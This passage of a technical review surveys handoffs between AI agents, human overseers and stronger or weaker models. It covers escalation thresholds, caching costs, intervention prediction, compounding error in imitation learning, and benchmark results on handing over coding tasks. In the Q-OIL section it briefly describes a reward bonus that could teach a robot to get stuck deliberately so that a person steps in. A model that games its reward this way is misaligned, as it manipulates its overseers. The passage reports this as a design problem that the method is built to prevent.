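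Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error is four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct escalation decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length without that information didn't help either, but the two together raised the share to 78.8%. Training it on worked calculations that weigh errors against escalations raised the share to almost 100%, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. Those calculations used the accuracy stated in the prompt. When the prompt left it out, the trained model made up a figure and the share fell to about 84%. The training teaches the model what threshold to use but not how to estimate the accuracy it compares with that threshold, and an agent in the middle of a task usually isn't given that figure.

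### The price of rereading

A model that takes over also has to read what has happened so far. Language-model agents normally send the whole transcript back to the model at every turn. Providers can cache the processed text and charge much less for reading it again, but one model can't use another's cache. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs and found that about 98.6% of the input could come from the cache. Charging full price for all input overstated the cost of a run about sevenfold. That figure assumes nearly perfect caching and falls to 2.4 times if the cache works 75% as well.

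This changes when a downshift to a cheaper model saves money. The cheaper model has to read the transcript at its full price, $p_W^{\text{in}}$, while the strong model would pay only its cached price, $p_S^{\text{cache}}$. Leaving aside the cost of output, running a turn on the cheaper model saves money only if

$$p_W^{\text{in}}<p_S^{\text{cache}}.$$

A strong model that charges \$3 per million tokens, or \$0.30 per million from the cache, can read a cached transcript of 50,000 tokens for 1.5 cents. Switching to a model that charges \$0.60 per million doubles that cost to 3 cents, even though its uncached price is 80% lower, because the new model has not cached the transcript. At \$0.15 per million, the new model reads the transcript for 0.75 cents, so switching saves money.

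Escalation has the same problem in reverse. If the provider hasn't kept the transcript from an earlier call, a strong model called in for one step reads it at ten times the cached price, so escalating one step in ten can cost as much in strong-model input as using the strong model throughout. Piatrashyn and colleagues reported that deferral cut the cost of the ALFWorld runs from about \$45 to \$16, but they charged every token at its list price. With caching, the saving would be smaller, because a model that acts at every step benefits most from a cache.

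Rereading is a switching cost that grows with the length of the transcript, so the stay-put band widens as a run goes on. It also favours longer segments over single steps, because the new model can use its own cache from its second step. In AgentCollab, letting the large model stay longer after repeated failures reduced switching from 50% to 45% of steps, and both accuracy and speed rose slightly. Gao, Liu and colleagues measured actual running time, so their speeds include rereading. SWE-Router mostly avoids rereading because its strong model starts from a short description. Kumar and Pandey object that SWE-Router's accounting uses a fixed cost per task and so ignores caching.

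The number of turns may affect a run's cost more than the price of each turn. In the 600 runs, the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average length of the tools' output explained 4%. Some of that relationship is automatic, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Still, a handoff that ends a long, unproductive run early avoids rereading its transcript on every later turn.

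### When people step in

A person watching the agent work can also trigger a handoff. In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension in which a web agent shows each proposed action for up to five seconds and carries it out unless the user objects. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. The user can pause the agent, take a few steps and then let it resume.

Three of the researchers tested the system on 27 web tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent alone completed 48% of the tasks, a person alone 89%, and the two together 95%. The advantage over a person alone is fewer than two tasks, and the testers had built the system themselves. When the two worked together, the person took 1.1 of the 7.5 steps in an average run, usually stepping in when the agent repeated an invalid action or did something obviously wrong.

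A larger study, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 400 runs by 20 people using the same extension. Participants intervened to correct errors, but also because the agent's choice didn't match a preference they had never stated, such as a brand of toothpaste. The agent may assign such a choice a high probability, in which case its token probabilities would give no warning. People also took over for features that agents handled badly, such as drop-down menus and the puzzles that websites use to block bots. Some participants rarely intervened, some stepped in briefly and handed control back, and others took over late and finished the task themselves.

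From these 400 runs, Huq, Wang and colleagues trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The models saw a screenshot, the history and the proposed action. Depending on the model, prediction improved by 61% to 63% over untrained versions, and users rated agents with these predictions 36.8% more useful. Accuracy alone says little here. Only about one step in eight was an intervention, so a model that never predicts one is right almost 88% of the time. The researchers therefore also scored the timing of each prediction:

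$$\text{PTS}=\frac{\sigma\big(\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}-0.2\sum_i d_i^2\big)}{\sigma(1)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step, $d_i$ is the distance in steps of each earlier false alarm, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A perfect prediction scores 1. A model that never predicts an intervention scores 0.68 by this formula, while one that finds the right step after a false alarm three steps earlier scores only 0.42. A model therefore scores higher for staying silent than for warning early, even where a warning would have prevented damage.

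Some interventions can't be predicted from the agent's work because they happen when the user wants something new. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) simulates such a change by replaying a web agent's run and inserting a new request after a set proportion of the steps.

How often people step in also depends on how they supervise. The Decoder reported Anthropic data showing that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted about 9% of the agent's steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have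 given up before reaching 750 sessions. A low interruption rate can therefore mean that the agent is working well, or that its user has already stopped the bad steps at the approval stage. A model trained only on interruptions would learn to continue in both cases.

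## How errors compound before and after a handoff

A late interruption usually leaves more to repair, because a machine that has made one error is often more likely to make another. Researchers first analysed this problem, *compounding error*, in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded runs. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded step as a separate example of a state and the action the expert chose there. The learner sees only states that the expert reached. If an expert driver never put a wheel on the grass, the recordings contain no example of getting back onto the road.

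### From one slip to a lost run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such a policy can grow with the square of the horizon. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $L$ be the horizon, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert at step $t$, measured on the expert's states. Until its first slip, the learner reaches the same states as the expert, so the chance of a first slip at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case the slip spoils that step and all the later ones, $L-t+1$ in total. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\epsilon$ the average of the $\epsilon_t$, then

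$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{L}\epsilon_t\,(L-t+1)\;\le\;L^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $L$ comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps each error can spoil.

Take a task of 100 steps with a 1% chance of a slip at each step and no way back. The expected number of steps in a bad state is $\sum_{t=1}^{100}(1-0.99^t)$, or about 37. Other horizons and error rates give:

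| Chance of a slip per step | Bad steps out of 100 | Bad steps out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.2 | 114.3 |
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 18.8 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the horizon almost quadruples the number of bad steps. At the higher rate, doubling it only triples the number, because most of the longer runs have already gone wrong.

If the machine or a person who takes over recovers from each slip within three steps, the expected number of bad steps is at most 3, because a run has at most one slip on average. If noticing and repairing a slip takes ten steps, the bound is 10. Both bounds grow in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

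Some slips are irreversible, so a takeover cannot repair them. In the grid worlds that Piatrashyn and colleagues describe, stepping onto a lava tile can ruin the whole run. If one slip in ten is irreversible, those slips alone cause about 4.9 bad steps per 100, whoever takes over afterwards. The reversible slips add at most 2.7 if each repair takes three steps, and faster takeovers would reduce only this second number.

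### Recoverability decides what a takeover can save

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this contrast into a theorem. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert act from then on. The recoverability $u$ is an upper limit on the damage from one wrong action:

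$$Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))\;\le\;u.$$

If the learner disagrees with the expert on a share $\epsilon$ of the states that *it* reaches, then $J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uL\epsilon$.

The proof is a series of imaginary handoffs. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the policy in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the run. With $t=0$ the expert does everything, and with $t=L$ the learner does, so

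$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big].$$

Each bracket is the extra cost of handing over one step later. It is zero if the learner picks the expert's action at that step and at most $u$ otherwise. Over $L$ steps with an average error rate of $\epsilon$, the brackets add up to at most $uL\epsilon$.

The same quantity, $u$, determines whether a real takeover can help. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with 60 steps left and can't recover by itself. If it stays in control, all 60 steps are bad. An expert who takes over immediately may still incur up to $u$ bad steps, so the takeover avoids at least $60-u$. If $u$ is 3, it avoids at least 57. If $u$ is 60, it may avoid none, and the handoff has to come before the mistake, as in the HIV example. Waiting also allows more wrong actions, each of which can add as many as $u$ bad steps to those the expert still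 faces.

Ross and colleagues note that $u$ stays small if the expert can return within a few steps to roughly the states it would otherwise have reached. But $u$ is a worst case over all the states the learner can reach, so one lava tile can make it as large as the horizon. In the example with irreversible slips, the bound would be 100 bad steps, although the expected number is below 8. The average damage from the slips a machine actually makes is a better guide than $u$ to whether takeovers are worthwhile.

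### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The linear bound needs a low error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, and demonstrations alone don't supply those. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect them:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't wander into irrelevant states.
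3. The expert gives the action they would have chosen in every state that came up.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

With unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uL$ is enough for DAgger to find a policy whose cost is at most $J(\pi^*)+uL\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. These states are more varied than the expert's, so $\epsilon_N$ may well be higher than a cloned policy's error rate on demonstrations. DAgger improves on cloning when recovery from errors is easy enough to offset this difference. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., it outperformed earlier methods.

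### What newer theory changed

The quadratic bound holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, held the number of demonstrations fixed instead. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the horizon grows. Their analysis uses the probability $p$ that the learner departs from the expert *anywhere* in a run. If total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $Rp$. They proved that for a learner trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability, the loss is at most

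$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon doesn't appear. If each step can contribute up to 1, then $R=L$ and the loss grows linearly. A learner with a 10% chance of departing from the expert somewhere in the run would lose at most 10 steps out of 100, or 20 out of 200.

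This result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a set of policies that includes the expert's. The learner must also share what it learns across steps. If it trains a separate policy for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the horizon and the quadratic growth returns. Under these conditions, querying the expert during training brings no general improvement, even if every mistake is easy to repair. It can still help in particular tasks, such as one Foster and colleagues construct in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a wrong first move is easy to correct at the second step.

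Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. The loss did not grow with the horizon on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the more complex policy that longer sequences require.

Experts also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is drawn from a noise distribution with probability $\eta$ at each step, while the learner tries to match the expert without the noise. The number of demonstrations needed to learn from recordings alone grows as $(1-\eta)^{-L}$, where $L$ is the number of steps. With 5% noise, this factor is about 170 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200. The chance that a 100-step demonstration contains no noise is 0.6%. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about its own states, the number of rounds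 needed grows only polynomially with $L$. This is an argument for interactive training when the expert is a tired person or an imperfect language model.

Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A cloned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so the learner departs from the expert at nearly every step and $p$ is no longer useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The demonstrations may fit two different systems, and imitating the expert's corrections for one can destabilise the other. On a simulated system built to be hard in this way, sending no commands eventually did better than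 any learned policy.

When errors grow exponentially, a late takeover leaves a much larger error to correct. If a robot arm is 1 millimetre off and the error grows by 10% per step, it is 2.6 millimetres off after ten steps and 117 millimetres off after fifty. Simchowitz and colleagues found that demonstrations covering a wider range of states prevent exponential growth if the expert's own corrections keep the system stable. If the system may be unstable and the demonstrations lack that range, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

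More complex policies can also help, including ones that predict a *chunk* of several actions and carry it out before observing the state again. The common explanation, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation. It proves that a cloned policy's error can grow as $2^L$ and that chunking reduces this growth. But a policy that chooses a new action at every step from a delayed state achieves the same reduction.

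Chunking doesn't teach a robot to recover, either. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracks what happens after an error enters a run under chunked policies. States from which the error clearly died out were uncommon. Where the researchers could determine a rate, errors often grew, whether the robot finished its chunk or replanned. They conclude that recovery needs explicit training on deviations.

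### Language models that repeat their own mistakes

In the 100-step example, the chance of a new slip stays at 1% as long as the task is on track. For some language models, it rises after each mistake because the mistake remains in the text the model reads. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

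Almost all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy fell as the run went on. The growing length of the text could cause this by itself, so Sinha and colleagues held the length constant and replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

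If the chance of a slip is 1% per step at first and 3% after the first slip, the expected number of slips in 100 steps rises from 1 to 1.7. Even a slip with no outside consequences can make later slips more likely by staying in the transcript. This matters for short handoffs, because a large model that corrects one step and then returns control leaves the small model's earlier mistakes in place.

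Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the text helped the other models, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

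The effect may therefore be weaker in newer agents that reason at each step. The evidence is also less certain outside the artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying earlier actions in its record, or it may have failed to find an alternative.

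### Takeovers as training data

In DAgger, the expert has to say what they would do while the learner is in control. A person watching a car steer itself, for example, has to name a steering angle without feeling how the car responds. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by letting the human decide when to take over. The human then drives until the situation is safe again, and the learner trains on those segments.

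In robot-gated variants, the machine decides when to switch control. SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, trains a second model to predict when the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's, and hands control to the expert at those moments. LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, uses different thresholds for calling the human and for returning control. The gap between the thresholds works like the stay-put band and reduces the number of switches.

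Methods that copy these corrections assume that the human's actions are good. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Q-OIL* with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its estimates of future reward to judge each action.

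People took over after the estimated value of the state had stopped rising or had fallen for several steps, which is much the same signal as AgentCollab's progress flag. They did not react to single bad actions, since by the reference policy's estimates the robot's actions were about equally good in states where people stepped in and states where they didn't. Their corrections were worse than their own full demonstrations and often failed to improve the situation. Many of the corrections also followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

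Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the reward for each step under human control. On its own, this bonus would teach the robot to get stuck so that someone would help, because reinforcement learning also credits the earlier steps that led to a reward. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without. The robot chooses actions using the first, which takes the value of later states from the second. The paper reports 10–50% higher success than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

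*BEE* (2026) starts from the related observation that corrections are consistent in some dimensions of a movement and variable in others. The robot follows the human closely in the consistent dimensions and has more freedom in the rest. Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average, while two other learning methods with the same amount of online data reached 57.5% and 42.1%. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

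Training on recoveries also helps, though less. *CARE* (2026) adds corrective movements to the training of robot policies that work from images and instructions. On four tasks with a two-armed robot, with 100 trials per task, it raised one policy's average success rate from 30.8% to 50.0% and another's from 18.8% to 31.3%. FailSafe, an earlier recovery method, reached 36.3% and 24.0% with the same two policies. These comparisons test whole systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the corrective data.

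Intervention data also show recoveries only from states where someone chose to step in, and more careful learning can't remove this weakness. Suppose a robot slips 100 times. In 60 cases it recovers by itself within two steps, and nobody intervenes. In 30 it gets stuck, and a person takes over and fixes the problem in eight steps. In the other 10 it breaks something, and the person restarts the run without attempting a correction. The recorded takeovers show a success rate of 100% and a repair time of eight steps. A designer who estimated recoverability from them would miss the 10 irreversible failures.

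The eight steps are also a poor guide to earlier takeovers. People in the *Q-OIL* study waited until progress stalled, so their data contain few repairs that began right after a slip, when the robot might have needed only a small correction. A lack of intervention also doesn't prove that an action was good, since the person may have been waiting to see whether the robot would recover. Researchers can collect some of the missing recoveries by disturbing the robot deliberately, for example by nudging it off course at randomly chosen steps, and recording how an expert brings it back. Errors that cause irreversible damage are safer to study in simulation.

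## What the new controller inherits

An expert correcting a robot that has been nudged off course mainly needs to see where the robot is. A model or person taking over a half-written program also needs to know what the first controller tried, found out and promised. The new controller therefore inherits this history along with the state of the world, and each part of what it inherits can make it do worse than if it had been in control from the start.

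### Three sources of loss

Suppose a small language model has spent 40 steps on a software bug when a stronger model takes over. The small model may have left broken code for the strong one to repair. Its transcript may contain a wrong theory of the bug, which the strong model goes on to follow. If it passes on only a short note, it may leave out a test result that the strong model then has to rediscover. A low success rate after the handoff doesn't show which of these went wrong, so each one needs its own comparison:

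| Source of loss | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Damage to the world | The same receiver, without a transcript, starts from the original files or from the changed ones |
| A misleading record | The same receiver starts from the same changed files, with or without the transcript |
| Missing knowledge | The same receiver gets the full record or only a note |

Comparing results with and without the transcript measures only its net effect, because a transcript can both inform and mislead the new controller. A difference of zero could mean that the two effects cancelled out.

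### The Handoff Tax

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of changed files and of transcripts in one experiment. The experiment used the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (weak) with Claude Opus 4.7 (strong) and GPT-5.6 Luna (weak) with GPT-5.6 Sol (strong). Each run switched models at a set step, either from weak to strong (an escalation) or from strong to weak (a downshift).

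The receiver always worked on the files as the first model had left them. What else it received depended on the *handoff interface*:

- the full transcript
- a summary written by the outgoing model
- a summary written by the incoming model
- no transcript, only the original task and a message that an earlier agent's changes were still in the files

The seven switch points ranged from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the starting model needs when it works alone. The researchers calculated these percentiles separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, because easy tasks tend to finish sooner and would otherwise drop out first. With two directions and two single-model baselines, this makes 58 configurations per pair and 58,000 runs in total.

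A run that finishes before the switch point contains no handoff, so Ganz and colleagues compared the interfaces only on tasks that reached the switch under all four. They recalculated the single-model results on the same tasks. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost in dollars. For the restart row's cost, they added the cost of the weak model's abandoned steps to the cost of a separate run in which the strong model started from the original files.

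| | Claude, escalation | GPT, escalation | Claude, downshift | GPT, downshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | 60.7% / 0.40 | 58.7% / 0.06 | 54.6% / 0.41 | 63.6% / 0.05 |
| Strong model only | 79.2% / 0.72 | 83.7% / 0.47 | 75.8% / 0.85 | 85.8% / 0.47 |
| Full transcript | 69.2% / 1.61 | 67.5% / 0.36 | 65.6% / 0.51 | 81.0% / 0.41 |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8% / 0.75 | 68.8% / 0.27 | 66.8% / 0.52 | 79.8% / 0.43 |
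| Summary by incoming model | 69.6% / 0.98 | 68.8% / 0.43 | 63.7% / 0.53 | 80.4% / 0.42 |
| No transcript | 72.4% / 0.81 | 79.7% / 0.50 | 60.9% / 0.59 | 75.4% / 0.43 |
| Restart | 79.2% / 0.90 | 83.7% / 0.51 | not run | not run |

If $R$ is the success rate of a handoff, the share of the quality gap that it recovers is

$$\frac{R-R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}}-R_{\text{weak}}}.$$

Escalation with the full transcript recovered 47% of the gap for Claude and 36% for GPT, averaged over the switch points. Keeping the edited files but dropping the transcript recovered 64% for Claude and 84% for GPT.

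These results let us roughly divide the loss between the changed files and the transcript. With the Claude pair, Opus solved 79.2% from the original files, 72.4% from Haiku's files without the transcript and 69.2% with it. The changed files thus account for 6.8 of the 10 points lost, and the transcript for the other 3.2 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0). With the GPT pair, the files account for 4.0 points and the transcript for 12.2 (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 15.4).

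The average step counts suggest that the transcript harmed the two handoffs in different ways. Opus took about 27 steps after the switch with or without Haiku's transcript, and 31 when it started afresh, so the earlier work saved it few steps. But each step cost about twice as much with the transcript, because Opus had to reread it every time. Sol took only about 7 steps with Luna's transcript, versus 15 without it and 17 when it started afresh. Sol may often have accepted Luna's solution and stopped early, which would explain why these handoffs were cheap but recovered little.

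When Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. Later escalations recovered less of the gap. With the full transcript, the Claude pair recovered an average of 57% over the three earliest switch points and 39% over the four latest.

In downshifts, the result was reversed. Weak models' solve rate was about 5 percentage points higher with the strong model's transcript than without it, in both pairs. Without the transcript, they also took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as with the strong model's summary, probably because they had to rediscover what the strong model had already found.

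### Is the handoff better than a coin toss?

A designer can get results between those of the two models without any handoffs, by giving a random share of tasks to the strong model from the start. A share of 40% recovers 40% of the quality gap and keeps 60% of the weak model's cost saving. For any such share, the two percentages add up to 100, so a handoff beats random assignment only if its own two percentages add up to more. *The Handoff Tax* reports both for coding and for two further kinds of task:

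| Handoff with full transcript | Quality gap recovered | Cost saving kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, coding, escalation | 47% | −285% | −238 |
| GPT, coding, escalation | 36% | 26% | 62 |
| Claude, coding, downshift | 50% | 80% | 130 |
| GPT, coding, downshift | 79% | 14% | 93 |
| Claude, conversation, escalation | 86% | 36% | 122 |
| Claude, conversation, downshift | 31% | 53% | 84 |
| GPT, web search, escalation | 96% | −30% | 66 |
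| GPT, web search, downshift | 57% | 77% | 134 |

For the GPT pair on coding tasks, random assignment would have done slightly better than downshifting, which Ganz and colleagues call a favourable middle course. No interface brought escalation on coding tasks above 100 either, except on the hardest tasks with the Claude pair. There, escalation with the outgoing model's summary reached 116, but each switch point had only about 24 tasks.

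Escalation did well in the conversations because the user's requirements arrived one per turn. Only the model that acted last saw all of them, so it helped for that model to be the strong one. Some requirements also appeared only in the transcript. In the coding tasks, the original description contained everything the user had asked for, so a receiver could get the requirements without the transcript.

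### Handing over once the hard part is done

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on 113 long software tasks from DeepSWE and on Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. The weak model was usually Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a workstation. The experiments replayed recorded runs up to a fixed fraction of their length, then had another model continue. The receiving model either had the transcript in its context or could search a log file of all earlier commands and outputs.

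In escalations, the log file led to higher accuracy than the transcript in 10 of 12 comparisons. In downshifts from two of the three strong models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the transcript did better in 7 of 8. Downshifts from GPT-5.6 Sol usually went better with the log file. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because Sol's transcript doesn't include its full reasoning and is therefore less informative. Apart from Sol's downshifts, these results match the pattern in *The Handoff Tax*, where a strong receiver does better with less of the weak model's history in its context and a weak receiver does better with more of the strong model's.

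The escalation results seem to conflict, because Sol sometimes solved more tasks after taking over from Qwen than it did alone. Converting the DeepSWE results into shares of the quality gap makes them easier to compare:

| Strong model | Transcript, at 30% | Log file, at 30% | Transcript, at 75% | Log file, at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 69% | 105% | 30% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 74% | 18% | 48% |
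| GPT-5.6 Sol | 114% | 107% | 75% | 98% |

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. In *The Handoff Tax*, escalation happened on average after about 47 of Haiku's 80 steps, or 10 of Luna's 14, so the handoffs at 75% are the closer match. In those handoffs, GLM and Kimi did about as badly with the full transcript as the strong models had in the earlier study.

Sol is still an exception. It ran at maximum reasoning effort in this study and at medium effort in *The Handoff Tax*, which may have made it less likely to accept another model's work. Li and colleagues also handed over every task, while Ganz and colleagues excluded runs that the weak model finished before the switch. The values above 100% are weak evidence that a head start from Qwen helps. With the log file, Sol solved only three more tasks than it did alone, and in another part of the same study it scored slightly higher alone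 than in these escalations.

*AgentBaton* does not test a restart, but its costs allow a comparison. Li and colleagues treat Qwen as free, so a restart costs the same as using the strong model alone. When Sol took over with the log file 75% of the way through, it solved 67.3% of tasks at \$5.74 each, while restarting would have solved 68.1% at \$5.32. When Kimi took over at 30%, it solved 62.0% at \$4.45, against 73.5% at \$4.73 for a restart. Only GLM and Sol at 30% with the log file solved slightly more tasks than a restart at a slightly lower cost.

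To find out when a downshift works, Li and colleagues looked at tasks on which Qwen failed after one handoff point and succeeded after the next. Between those two points, the strong model had typically produced a working draft, received feedback from a real test or inspection, and narrowed down the remaining work. The feedback could be negative. In one case, GLM's file compressor still failed, but GLM had traced the fault to a small part of the encoder, and Qwen then rewrote the encoder successfully.

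Describing these signs to the strong models and asking them to hand over did not work reliably. On the 113 DeepSWE tasks, Kimi never handed over and GLM handed over six times. Sol handed over every time, but the average cost was still \$3.75, compared with \$5.32 for Sol alone.

Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate detector, a language model with 2 billion parameters that reads the run after every turn and decides whether to hand over. They trained it on 4,000 runs in which another AI system, Codex, had marked the earliest suitable point for handing over. Across 11 pairs of models and both benchmarks, the detector reduced costs by 65.9% on average. Treating Qwen as free inflates this figure only slightly, because the average saving was about 64% when the receiver was Luna, a paid model.

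The effect on accuracy is less certain. Accuracy fell by at least 5% of its original value in 10 of the 22 combinations of models and benchmark. The largest gain, from 67.3% to 76.1%, came when Claude Opus 5 handed over to Luna. But GLM alone, at the same effort setting, scored 61.1% in one part of the study and 69.0% in another, so chance could produce a difference almost as large. Handing over at a fixed fraction of the run did about as well as using the detector, although it requires knowing in advance how long the run will be.

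Codex marked handoff points without seeing how any receiver did afterwards, so the detector learned to recognise work that looks ready to hand off. It picks the same point whether the receiving model is strong or weak. On DeepSWE, Luna solved 67.3% of tasks after taking over from Sol, and Qwen solved 60.2%. A detector trained on receivers' results could let Sol continue for longer when Qwen is the receiver.

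### A foreign record with nothing broken

In coding tasks, the transcript and the files come from the same model, so a bad theory often comes with bad edits. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, avoided this by studying conversations with no outside world to damage. One model wrote all the turns except the last, and another wrote the last one. They tested every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. If $s_{A\to B}$ is the score when $A$ writes the history and $B$ finishes, the effect of the switch is

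$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mathbb{E}[s_{A\to B}-s_{B\to B}].$$

The receiver is the same in both terms, and only the author of the history differs.

In CoQA, models answer questions about a passage. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale when GPT-5-nano had given the earlier answers. Missing information doesn't explain the loss, because the passage stays in view throughout. Khraishi and colleagues think a model that takes over sometimes stays consistent with earlier answers instead of going back to the text.

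A history written by another model could also help. In Multi-IF, where the user adds formatting and other requirements over three turns, GPT-5-nano satisfied all of them 13 percentage points more often after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two replies. Some of that improvement may come from better early replies, which also affect the score. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 16 showed a significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each.

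Testing every pair becomes expensive as the number of models grows. Khraishi and colleagues therefore fitted a simpler model,

$$\Delta_{A\to B}=\mu+\alpha_A+\beta_B+\varepsilon_{A,B},$$

in which $\alpha_A$ is the average influence of $A$'s histories and $\beta_B$ is how $B$ responds to histories by other models. It explained 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. A model's influence on others was fairly similar on the two benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.6, but its response to foreign histories was not, with a correlation of about 0.2. A designer can't assume that a receiver that copes well in one kind of task will cope well in another.

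### What the record saves, and what notes lose

Transcripts can help a receiver that is not clearly stronger than the model it replaces, so the results for escalation don't justify always leaving them out. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen agent at 181 points in 75 software tasks and let Qwen, Gemma or Devstral continue from the same files. With the full transcript, the receivers' solve rates were 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points higher than with the files alone, and the median number of actions and tool responses fell by 57% to 59%. Written notes reduced that number by 20% to 46%, but only Devstral solved significantly more tasks with them.

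The files alone were least useful after a failed test. The code showed the first model's latest change, but not why the model had made it or which test had failed. The structured notes in this study therefore recorded the changed files, the test results, what was still uncertain, what might need undoing and what the receiver should check.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied what such notes leave out, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, a player has to work out from four lamps how to set two dials before pressing a button. Each attempt, or life, earns 0 to 5 marks. The starting situation changes from one life to the next but the rules don't, so a useful note has to state a rule. A 300-character note by the game's designer is enough for a model to succeed almost every time.

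Liu compared four arrangements over eight lives:

- *Memory*: one agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything.
- *Record relay*: a new agent plays each life and receives the full record of all earlier ones.
- *Compaction relay*: each new agent receives a 300-character note, whose writer could read the full record.
- *Relay*: each new agent receives a 300-character note, whose writer had seen only the previous note and one life.

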